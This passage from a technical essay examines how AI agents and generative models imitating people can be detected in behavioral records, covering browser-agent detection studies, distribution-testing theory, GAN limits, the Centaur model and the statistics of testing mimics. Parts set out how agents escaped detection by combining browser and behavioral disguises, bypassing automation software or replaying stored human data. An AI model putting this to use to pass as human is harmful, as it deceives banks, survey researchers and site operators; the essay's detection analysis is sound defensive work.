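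Part of the behavioral signal came from agents that didn't finish the task. The features included which pages each visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. More capable agents will probably finish, and this difference will disappear even if nobody is trying to imitate people. The human sample was also small, and no errors among 30 people is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 10%. To protect their privacy, the participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the software features that distinguished humans from agents may partly reflect that laptop's setup.

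### Behavior and the software that delivers it

A website's record of a click depends on the actor's decision to click and on the software that delivers the click to the page. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* provides the clearest evidence about delivery. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. They then tested 1,274 disguised sessions, including 524 that replayed the cursor paths of real people. Ten versions of each of three classifiers detected every session, disguised or not. The results for the disguised sessions are more informative, because the classifiers had trained on most of the others.

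The agents stood out because the automation software left out events that hardware produces. A physical mouse sends a stream of small movements before a click, and its wheel sends scrolling events. These events were sparse or missing in the agents' sessions. Detection still worked when the researchers removed every feature that might reveal the task, such as typing speed. This partly answers the objection that the people and the agents did different tasks.

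The researchers also designed four features to capture an agent's rhythm of waiting for the language model and then acting in a burst. The classifier still detected every agent when they removed all four. The rhythm may still be real, but a classifier doesn't need it when missing events already identify every agent.

Evidence about how actions reach the browser remains useful however much the mimic's choices, paths or pauses improve, because it doesn't depend on them. It fails if the actions reach the browser in a different way, and according to the paper, agents that bypass this kind of automation software should escape detection. It is also useless to a bank whose records contain only payments and times.

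Behavioral evidence varies more in how long it stays useful. Typing with only a few milliseconds between keys reflects a program's settings, and any serious imitation would remove it. Differences in what the actor does next, and in how that depends on what it has just read or done, are harder to remove because the mimic must match a joint distribution. These differences are also likely to be smaller, like the correlation between payment size and time, so the bank needs more observations to use them.

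### Which model drives an agent

Research on identifying the language model behind an agent gives the best evidence that decisions themselves leave a pattern. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. All the models controlled the browser through the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes, so the differences between them came mainly from each model's decisions and timing.

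A classifier that identified models from 41 features of their actions and timing had an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. F1 for the most recognizable model was 0.96. Average F1 rose from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.72 after 100 and 0.75 with the whole session. A model's accuracy on one set of questions was almost unrelated to how recognizable it was.

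Timing was the strongest signal, and random delays between actions made a classifier much less accurate when it wasn't retrained. Retraining on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, partly because the classifier then relied more on which keys the agents pressed and where they clicked. Giving every agent the same browsing instructions had a similar effect in a test with four models. F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44 but rose to 0.96 after retraining, so the instructions had changed the models' habits but left the models distinguishable from one another.

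However, even these patterns in decisions depend on the software and the website. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one harness and tested on another, F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21 for six models, where guessing would give 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought it back to about 0.76. A classifier trained on one website and tested on the other scored below 0.30. A bank would need examples from its own website and from the combinations of model and harness it expects to see.

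The classifier also did not reliably detect models that were absent from its training data. Its AUC for separating unknown models from known ones was above 0.60 for most, but one of the 14 scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. The study also included no human sessions. It shows that models differ from one another when they are not asked to imitate people, but not how much of its distinctive behavior a model would retain after training on human records.

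### Agents that were not trying to pass

Most of the agents in these studies were not trying to imitate people. Wang notes that the seven browsing agents don't evade detection in their standard form, and expects behavioral features to weaken as agents become more humanlike. Kang and colleagues argue that an agent that disguises only some features will probably remain detectable, but they did not test this. They also concede that their method couldn't identify an agent that perfectly reproduced human browsing and network traces.

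Where agents did use a disguise, it was usually partial. The replayed cursor paths changed the agents' behavior but not the way the software delivered it, while the anti-detection settings that Fayolle and colleagues tested mostly changed the browser. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of disguise in November 2026. An agent with either one remained detectable, but an agent with both passed every check in the paper's benchmark. A bank therefore can't use high detection rates for agents with no disguise, or only one, to predict how it would fare against a thorough mimic. The timing between actions still provided a usable signal, so passing the checks did not make the agent's behavior identical to a person's.

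## What a generative model can match, and from what data

Each disguise described so far imitated only the features that someone had thought to include. A generative model trained on complete human records learns how likely each action is given everything that came before, including patterns that no detector's designer has noticed. It could match anything a detector checks if it had unlimited data and computing power, but with finite data it makes errors, and the bank can estimate how long a record it needs to find them.

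### Learning patterns that nobody has named

A low total variation distance (TV) between whole human and automated records limits every detector, including future ones, because no calculation on the records can increase that distance. Canonne (2023) calls this rule the data processing inequality in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*.

Models usually learn whole records by learning to predict the next step. The probability of a record is a product of such predictions:

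P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that gives the right probability at every step therefore has the right joint distribution. Training reduces the model's log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did next. Suppose people follow a short delay with another short one 60% of the time, but the model gives this a probability of only 20%. Correcting the error lowers the loss by an average of 0.38 nats for each delay that follows a short one, so training will tend to correct it even if the developer doesn't know that people act in bursts.

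*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends this reasoning to every detector up to a chosen size. Suppose a detector reads k tokens (steps of the sequence) and flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin of α. Making the flagged continuations less likely would then lower the model's prediction loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. If no reduction of that size is possible, no such detector exists. The developer doesn't need to know what the detector checks. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The required network size grows with the detector's size and the cube of k, but not with the length of the record.

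The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss on the true distribution, not just on a sample. It covers only tokens that follow a real history, but a program that has run an account from the start has only its own history to continue. The proof also allows the detector a small advantage in each window of k tokens, and the bank can combine these advantages over a long record. With an advantage of 0.01 per window, roughly 10,000 independent windows would be enough to detect the program.

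The loss is also a poor guide to whether a model is detectable. For a margin of 0.1 over 100 tokens, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.000025 nats per token. A model can come that close to the lowest possible loss and still have a flaw a detector could use.

### Why learning takes more data than testing

Suppose everyone chooses independently among k possible actions, with the same frequencies. According to Canonne, learning those frequencies to within a total variation distance of e takes on the order of k/e² observations. Checking whether an account follows known frequencies or differs from them by at least e takes only about √k/e² observations. Paninski proved in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* that this number is sufficient and necessary when all actions are equally common.

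Testing takes less data because the bank only has to detect that the program performs some actions too often, not identify which ones. It can do this by counting pairs of matching actions. Suppose people perform 10,000 actions equally often, while a program performs only half of them, also equally often. A record of 500 actions contains 124,750 pairs. On average, about 12 pairs match in a person's record and 25 in the program's. Flagging records with at least 22 matching pairs catches about three-quarters of such programs and wrongly flags about 1% of people, even though 500 observations cover at most a twentieth of the possible actions.

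A mimic has to learn and the bank only has to test. If the mimic learns from M human observations, its error e is about √(k/M), because k/e² is then M. The bank needs about √k/e² observations to detect an error of that size. Substituting k/M for e² gives

√k ÷ (k/M) = M/√k

The following table applies this to a mimic trained on 100 million observations.

| Possible actions (k) | Mimic's error (e) | Observations that expose it (M/√k) |
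|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

In the middle row, the bank needs about a million observations from one account to detect the mimic. A customer who performs ten recorded actions a day would take about 270 years to produce them. This test will therefore probably never catch the mimic, although a long enough record would expose its imperfections.

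These figures leave out constant factors. For the χ² statistic from the timing tests, the factor is about 5. For N actions by a person, χ² averages k − 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2k). If a mimic copies the frequencies in its training data, sampling errors in those data raise the average by about N × k/M. The test catches 90% of such mimics at a false-positive rate of 1% when this increase is about 3.6 standard deviations, which gives N ≈ 5 × M/√k. With this factor, the bank in the middle row would need five million observations instead of one million.

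A detector retrained on the mimic's output can use the mimic's particular errors. Given the mimic's exact frequencies, it would need about 13 × M/k observations, or 130,000 in the same example. But to learn such small errors, the bank would need roughly as many observations of the mimic as the mimic had of people.

### What the comparison leaves out

The M/√k comparison is a stylized worst case that treats actions as unrelated to one another. Real actions also have an order, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast with length. With 10,000 possible actions there are 100 million ordered pairs, so 100 million observations provide about one example per pair. A model that had to learn each pair separately would learn very little from that data.

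Generative models avoid much of this problem because they are built on the assumption that similar situations lead to similar behavior. If a few hundred quantities determine most of a person's choices, the model has far less to learn than the number of sequences suggests. The bank can also use structure in behavior to detect mimics. In the earlier example of payment sizes and confirmation times, one missing correlation exposed 90% of mimics after 24 payments, because the bank knew which correlation to check.

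The frequencies themselves also affect the cost of testing. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, begin with a website owner who wants to know whether the mix of visitors has changed. They show that the number of visitors needed depends on the known distribution p, and is usually on the order of

(Σ pᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2) ÷ e²

For 10,000 equally common actions, the numerator is 100. If the second most common action is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, the numerator is about 50, so the bank needs half as many observations to detect an error of a given size. But the mimic also learns uneven frequencies more easily, which makes its error smaller, and in the χ² calculation the two effects cancel.

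The comparison also assumes that the bank knows the human frequencies exactly. If it has only samples of both human and suspect behavior, Canonne gives the number needed from each as about k^(2/3)/e^(4/3) + √k/e². With 10,000 actions (k) and an error of 0.01 (e), the second term is larger, so the number needed from each stays near a million. A large bank could easily collect that many human observations.

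Differences between people matter far more, because they force the bank to accept everyone within some distance of its baseline. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues) shows that if the bank accepts accounts within half the distance at which it rejects them, the number of observations it needs rises from about √k to about k/log k. For k = 10,000 possible actions, leaving out constants, that is an increase from 100 to about 1,100. If the bank accepts differences of 0.05 between customers, the mimic with an error of 0.01 is safe however long its record.

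### What fooling a discriminator proves

A developer might try to check a mimic by training a detector against it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) include this check in their training. One neural network, the generator, produces samples while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Training continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator can fail to distinguish a generator's output from real data even when the two distributions are far apart. A discriminator of limited size can compute only a limited variety of features, and a modest number of samples can match the real data on all of them at once.

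Suppose the bank has a million frozen detectors, each of which judges one record at a time, and a program picks its records at random from a library of real ones. If the library holds about 96,000 records, there is a 99% chance that all million detectors flag the program at a rate within one percentage point of their rate for people. Yet the total variation distance (TV) between the program and people is close to 1, because the program can produce only those 96,000 records and people can produce a practically unlimited number.

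Larger discriminators don't necessarily solve the problem. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some generators produce distributions far from their target, yet no discriminator in a broad class, including very large ones, can detect the difference. A developer therefore can't treat passing even a powerful discriminator as proof of a match, and the bank might face a mimic that differs from people in ways no practical detector can find.

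### How repeats expose a small library

The program with the library will eventually repeat a record, a weakness that can't be detected from a single record. If a program draws at random from N equally likely records, the first repeat comes after about √(πN/2) draws on average. That is about 125 draws for a library of 10,000 records and about 12,500 for 100 million. This is the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

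Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, measured the variety of images that GANs could generate by looking for duplicates in batches of their output. They used a computer to select the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye. Two kinds of GAN trained on celebrity faces produced a duplicate at least half the time in batches of about 400. This suggests that these GANs could generate fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, compared with the 200,000 images they were trained on. A third kind needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces.

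The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the networks had not just memorized their data. Arora and Zhang also trained GANs with discriminators of different sizes and found that variety grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size before leveling off. They call this experiment crude, but it fits the theory that a generator learns only as much variety as its discriminator can check. These networks are old, and newer kinds of model may produce more varied output. The test works on any generator, as long as the tester can recognize near-duplicates.

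One very common record can also produce early repeats. If a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time, a duplicate is likely within 20 samples, however varied the rest of its output is. Human sessions can easily look the same too, since many customers just log in, check their balance and leave. The bank therefore has to compare the rate of repeats with the human rate, or look only at records so detailed that people practically never repeat them, such as forty delays measured to the hundredth of a second. It can also pool suspect accounts. If 25 accounts share a library, five sessions from each provide 125 draws.

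Repeats appear because the program draws from its library at random. In *Sample Amplification*, Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) asked how many observations a program can pass off as real if it makes the best possible use of n real ones. Their hypothetical verifier knows the true distribution and has unlimited computing power but has never seen the n observations. The program can safely use each of these once, since they are genuine human observations. It can then add only on the order of n/√k invented ones before the verifier can tell, where k is the number of possible actions. With 100 million observations and 10,000 possible actions, that is roughly a million more.

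The M/√k limit therefore applies to behavior that a model invents, and a program that replays stored human behavior can pass as human for much longer. However, this result assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution, while an account's actions have to fit together as one person's history. If the verifier also has the stored observations, the program loses its advantage, and the problem becomes as hard as learning the distribution. Genuine data also doesn't help if the software delivers it unnaturally, as happened with the agents that replayed people's cursor paths.

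### Asking a language model to act at random

The theory describes what a well-trained model could do. Many automated actors instead use a general language model that has only been prompted to behave like a person, and such models are very bad at making random choices.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 picked 42 in 78% of its replies. It picked 7 in 97% of replies when the range was 1 to 10, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of replies. Models from five other families also had favorite numbers.

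*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When models wrote 1,000 numbers in a single reply, the median pass rate was 7%. When they were asked for one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, ten of the 11 failed on every distribution. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found similar failures when models had to answer 0 or 1 with stated probabilities. Its results suggest that asking a model for many answers and using only the last one, or a random one, may not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) recounts similar findings with coins and dice from 2023 onward.

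A program that decided this way would be easy to catch. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no decision and the program chose yes 85% of the time, the bank could catch about 90% of such programs after 22 independent decisions each, while wrongly flagging 1% of people.

But this weakness comes from having the model choose the action. A model trained on human records assigns a probability to every possible next action, and ordinary software can pick an action at random according to those probabilities. Researchers who simulate people with trained models do this. The quality of the imitation then depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

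### Predicting the next choice

The best-known model of human behavior is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, further trained on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains 10.68 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

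Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants from training and measured how well Centaur predicted each person's next choice from their earlier ones. Its log loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. It beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments absent from its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

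These are good predictions, but they don't show how closely Centaur's distribution matches the human one. Some of the loss is unavoidable because people are unpredictable, but the excess over that minimum adds up across a record. If the excess were only 0.01 nats per choice, a typical human record of 1,000 choices would be about 22,000 times as probable among people as under Centaur, and a detector that knew both distributions could easily tell human records from Centaur's.

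Online shopping actions are closer to what a bank or website records. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested language models on 230,965 actions from 31,865 real shopping sessions. With instructions alone, the models produced the shopper's actual next action 11.86% of the time. Further training on real clicks and artificially generated reasoning greatly improved their accuracy.

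Low accuracy of this kind doesn't necessarily make a program easy to detect, since another real shopper might also have done something else. A perfect mimic that drew its delays with the human frequencies in the bank's opening table (20%, 50% and 30%) would match a given person's next delay only 38% of the time. A program that always chose a medium delay would match 50% of the time, but the bank would soon notice the lack of variation. Always making the most likely choice gives the highest accuracy, but a program that imitates people must also make unlikely choices as often as they do.

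### Generating a whole record

A model that generates a record must continue from its own earlier choices instead of a person's. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a learning task. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one that pays off 80% of the time and one that pays off 20%. After 50 trials the probabilities switch without warning. People notice after several trials and change their choice.

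Suppose someone picks option 1 for the first 55 trials and option 2 for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, because each prediction uses the person's actual previous choice, including after the switch. When the model generates a sequence from its own previous choices instead, it never switches. Giving it a 1-in-99 chance of switching on each trial doesn't help much, because it then switches at random times unrelated to the payoffs.

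Namazova and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. It predicted choices in the switching task better than Llama did but adapted less well when it generated its own. In some of the 32 runs it never changed its choice after the switch, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. The reference data for this task came from a simulated learner, so the comparison with people is indirect. In a card-sorting test it was not trained on, Centaur stuck to outdated rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

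Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur generate its own choices, with better results. In the "horizon task", people choose between two options and have either one or six free choices to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12 and people earned 52.78, both with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Binz and colleagues called the averages comparable because the difference was reliably less than three points.

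Centaur would have to meet a stricter standard to evade a detector. Its average reward is 0.46 standard deviations from the human average. If rewards are normally distributed, a detector that uses only the reward from each run, and not the choices themselves, would have an AUC of 0.63. About 61 independent runs would be enough for it to detect Centaur 90% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%.

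The two groups also disagree about those choices. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues compared it with 31 people from the original experiment and found that it didn't adjust its choices to how many remained, and didn't shift from exploring to using the better option. The results may be compatible, because one describes exploration with a single fitted parameter and the other follows choices from trial to trial.

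Binz and colleagues have stronger evidence that Centaur reproduces differences between people. In an experiment that distinguishes two styles of learning, some of Centaur's runs followed one style, some the other, and some a mixture, much as people did. An operator of many accounts would need this variety.

Timing remains largely untested. Centaur generates choices, not response times, but Binz and colleagues showed that people took longer to respond when its predictions were less certain. A statistical model based on that uncertainty explained 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama. Both figures include stable differences that the statistical models estimated from the response times themselves, so Centaur's own contribution is smaller than 87%.

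Opinions of Centaur vary partly because psychologists want more from it than imitation. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it is heading toward a model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching outputs can't show whether a system thinks as people do. A bank can ignore both objections, because it sees only outputs. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from recent versions of Centaur as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but still recommends continually checking the model against human data it has not seen.

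Other researchers have tried to imitate particular people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) paired real customers of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with "digital twin" language-model agents based on each customer's persona. The twins had their own conversations with the assistant, so the study tested generation. They approximated their human counterparts in some respects but differed in others.

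According to *The AI interviewer*, Park and colleagues built more than 1,000 agents from interviews with real people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to a long-running social survey nearly as reliably as the people did two weeks later. This is a fair standard because people don't repeat their own answers perfectly. But a survey has no delays to imitate, and its questions come in a fixed order, so we can't infer much from the result about whether such an agent could run an account for months.

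## Checking whether a mimic has succeeded

A claim that a mimic is indistinguishable from people covers every possible detector, but a tester can try only some of them. The best a tester can do is look hard for a difference and then estimate how large a difference the search could have missed. To do this, the tester sets aside people whom neither the mimic nor the detectors have learned from, runs existing detectors on the mimic, trains a new detector on its output, and repeats the test on longer records. The tester then reports the AUC with an interval around it.

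### Setting aside people as well as sessions

A detector should be tested on people whose sessions it wasn't trained on. Suppose the tester has 50 sessions from each of 20 people and 1,000 sessions from a mimic. If the tester trains the detector on a random half of the sessions and tests it on the rest, everyone appears in both halves. The detector can then score well by learning the habits of these 20 people and labeling all other sessions as automated, including those of a 21st person. Training on ten of the people and testing on the other ten avoids this problem. If the mimic runs several accounts, all of an account's sessions should also go in the same half.

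The mimic's training data also matter, because a program that memorized real sessions would match the people it copied perfectly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, recommend comparing a generative model's output both with its training data and with data it has not seen. If the output is much closer to the training data, the model has memorized examples instead of learning the general distribution.

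Sessions from the same person also carry less information than the same number of sessions from different people. With m sessions per person and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective number of sessions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 people contribute ten sessions each and the correlation is 0.2, the 200 sessions are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. The tester can get a realistic interval for the AUC by drawing people at random from the sample many times, keeping each person's sessions together, and recalculating the AUC for each draw.

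It also helps to run the whole procedure on two groups of people, which should give an AUC close to 0.5. If it doesn't, the groups differ in something like equipment or recruitment, and a similar difference could explain a detector's success against the mimic. Wang's study of browsing agents may have had this problem, because people and agents used different computers.

### What a frozen detector can show

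Testing a program against a frozen detector shows whether it would get past an existing defense. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* that the result depends heavily on how much the program's designer knows about that defense. They put 12 tests for AI into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of people failed and that caught more than 40% of commercial AI agents. The most effective test checked for unusually fast or uniform typing.

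Independent experts then built agents to take the survey without being recognized. Experts who knew nothing about the survey's contents built six of these agents, and the tests caught all six every time. Another expert, who knew every test and could practice on the survey, built an agent that evaded four of the five tests every time. This expert did not try to evade the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA, so as not to break the terms and conditions of web browsers.

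The undetected agent took an average of 22.5 minutes to finish the survey, compared with 8.2 for people. None of the five tests measured completion time, but a detector trained on the agent's output could have used it. The agent matched people on the features it had information about, but probably moved further from them on completion time. Each run cost $6.23, and the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, doubt that cost will protect surveys for long, because AI agents are quickly getting cheaper. They add that operators can learn from published tests which behaviors to suppress, so detection rates may fall once the tests are public.

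Frozen detectors can also misclassify people as bots. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues warned that bots might already have entered one of their online experiments, citing the distribution of response times and how each response time depended on the last. Chetverikov compared their data with results from a similar offline task and concluded in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that the suspicion was unfounded. The original team accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that these response-time patterns could not establish that bots were present, but showed that AI agents can complete such experiments.

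A mimic that passes a fixed detector may still fail one trained to recognize it. In a November 2026 stress test of web-agent defenses, Nilforushan and colleagues found that detectors not trained on a learned mimic's output did no better than chance against it, while those trained on that output could partly distinguish the mimic from people.

### Training a new detector on the mimic

The classifier two-sample test is the standard way to look for any difference between a mimic and people, and it doesn't require the tester to decide in advance which features matter. The tester labels each session as human or mimic, trains a classifier on some of the sessions, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The tester then calculates how often guessing would do at least as well.

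If the mimic matches people exactly and the test set contains equal numbers of each, the classifier can only guess. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that its accuracy over n independent test sessions then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ (2√n). For 100 sessions this is five percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the chance of a significant result is approximately

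Φ((ε√n − 0.82) ÷ √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 60% of the time will reach significance in 64% of tests with 100 test sessions and in 89% of tests with 200.

The tester has to divide a limited number of sessions between training a classifier and testing it. A simple classifier needs fewer training sessions than a flexible one, which leaves more for the test, but it may miss a complicated pattern that is the only one distinguishing the mimic from humans.

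Accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier was. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities themselves. If p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a session came from the mimic, then

likelihood ratio = p ÷ (1 − p) × (human training sessions ÷ mimic training sessions)

When a classifier is trained on equal numbers of human and mimic samples, a predicted probability of 0.75 for one class corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of that class. A well-trained classifier therefore approximates the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test at a given false-positive rate, without requiring a formula for either distribution.

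High accuracy on new people and new mimic sessions is strong evidence that the records differ, but the difference may have little to do with behavior. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used the test on images from generative adversarial networks. Their classifiers distinguished generated images from real ones almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generated ones contained faint checkerboard patterns. To find out which networks produced the most natural images, the researchers had to compare the images using features that another network had learned from photographs. Similarly, a bank may catch a mimic by a quirk of its browser, even if its choices and timing are entirely human. The tester can train one detector on all the data and another on behavior alone to learn whether the mimic can be caught at all and whether its behavior is enough to catch it.

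Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be poor. The tester can train it on more data in stages and check whether accuracy is still rising. The tester can also plant a known difference, for example by lengthening every delay in some of the human records by 10%, and see whether the classifier finds it. If the classifier misses that difference, its failure to recognize the mimic is only weak evidence that the mimic has succeeded.

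Training a detector on examples of the mimic's output can make it much more accurate. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an AI agent take part in a reading experiment in which participants build sentences word by word. The agent's average accuracy and response times closely resembled people's. A detector trained only on human data flagged every record from the agent, but 65% of the records it flagged came from people. Adding a classifier trained on the agent's output removed all the errors. The researchers then told the agent to imitate people on every measure the detector used. The classifier still caught 90% of the agent's records and flagged no people. This agent therefore gained little from being told the measures, unlike the survey agent whose designer could practice on the tests.

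### The small-sample trap

A mimic can easily appear to pass if the test is too small. Suppose a tester has 11 human sessions and 10 from a mimic, all independent, and a detector that has already been trained on other data. If the mimic is perfect, the standard error of the measured AUC is

√((11 + 10 + 1) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10)) = 0.13

The measured AUC would then have to be at least 0.75 to differ significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level. If the true AUC is 0.70, about two times in three the measured value will fall below 0.75 and the tester will report that the detector did no better than chance.

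| Human and mimic sessions | Standard error of the AUC for a perfect mimic | Smallest significant AUC | Chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 0.13 | 0.75 | about 32% |
| 25 and 25 | 0.08 | 0.66 | about 70% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.06 | 0.61 | about 95% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.04 | 0.58 | over 99% |

With 11 human and 10 mimic sessions, a measured AUC of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.85. The mimic might be perfect, or the detector might separate it from people quite well. The result is even less informative if the tester also has to train the detector on these 21 sessions, because they provide so few examples to learn from.

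Longer records make a mimic much easier to detect, as the calculations on observation length showed. Even five independent sessions from each account would raise the AUC from 0.70 to 0.88. With the same 11 people and 10 mimic accounts, the chance of a significant result would then rise from about a third to over 90%. Lasting differences between people would reduce this gain, but the tester should still repeat the test with blocks of one, five and twenty sessions, because a mimic that passes on single sessions may be detectable over longer records.

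Dividing a fixed number of sessions into longer blocks yields fewer blocks. Two hundred sessions make only ten blocks of twenty, so a test of long records needs far more data than a test of single sessions. An AUC near 0.5 on a handful of long blocks is therefore weak evidence that the mimic has succeeded.

Repeated attempts make small tests even more misleading. Suppose a developer tests seven versions of a mimic, each on a fresh sample of 11 human and 10 mimic sessions, and every version has a true AUC of 0.70. The lowest of the seven measured AUCs will average about 0.54. If the developer reports only that version, it will seem to have almost succeeded, even though its score differs from the others only by luck. The chosen version therefore needs a new test on new people.

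Repeated revision can make a mimic more humanlike on some measures while leaving differences on others. In *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, researchers revised an agent's code seven times, each time after analyzing its output, and compared it with 796 people on a reaction-time task. The agent ended up within the human range on the skewness of its response times and on all three of the task's attention scores. But its successive response times were too strongly correlated, and their distribution had two peaks. Because the study tested only one agent, it can't show how reliably the agent would produce similar results.

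### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A conventional test assumes that the mimic matches people and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong. Small samples rarely provide strong evidence, so a tester who collects little data is more likely to find "no significant difference" than one who collects a lot. An equivalence test instead assumes that the mimic is noticeably different from people, and the mimic passes only if the data rule this out.

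The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the margin is an AUC of 0.55, the mimic passes when the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the AUC is below 0.55. With 11 human and 10 mimic sessions, this requires a measured AUC below 0.34, which even a perfect mimic would achieve only about one time in ten. The tester needs about 570 independent sessions of each kind to give a perfect mimic a 90% chance of passing.

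The margin should depend on how long the bank can watch an account. Under the normal model used earlier, the bank can catch a mimic with an AUC of 0.55 per session 90% of the time after about 410 independent sessions, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A margin of 0.55 may be good enough for an account used once a month, but an account used daily would reach 410 sessions in just over a year. If the mimic has to go undetected through five years of daily sessions, the margin has to be about 0.524, and the test needs about 2,500 independent sessions of each kind.

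AUC can also be the wrong quantity for the margin, because it can hide a program's rare but telltale actions. A bank that uses a strict false-positive rate should instead set the margin on the detector's power at that rate. This requires a large human sample, because with 100 people the cutoff for a 1% false-positive rate depends on a single person.

The interval applies only to the detector that produced it, however many sessions the tester collects. A narrow interval around 0.5 shows that this detector performs close to chance, but another detector might use a pattern that it missed. An equivalence test can therefore support a claim such as "these three detectors, trained on 2,000 sessions, have an AUC below 0.55", but not the claim that no detector could do better.

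### The survey agent that passed 99.8% of attention checks

The dispute over AI agents in online surveys is an example of researchers carrying out only some of these steps. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, November 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI agent on 20 attention checks, questions meant mainly to catch people who aren't reading properly. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed an impossible experience, such as having visited the moon, and it declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people.

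Dartmouth, Westwood's university, overstates the result in its announcement *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, which says that every detection method in current use failed to identify the agent. The study's attention checks were frozen detectors, and only one of the four papers they came from aimed to detect AI responses. Westwood did not train a detector on the agent's answers or compare them directly with a large human sample, and did not claim that they matched the human distribution.

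Passing nearly every check may even be a sign that a respondent is a program. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that people passed such checks 86% of the time in a test by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. If people passed each check 95% of the time, independently, only about 36% of them would pass 20 in a row, while an agent that passed each one 99.8% of the time would do so about 96% of the time. A perfect score would be weak evidence that any one respondent is a program, but a sample full of perfect scores would be suspicious.

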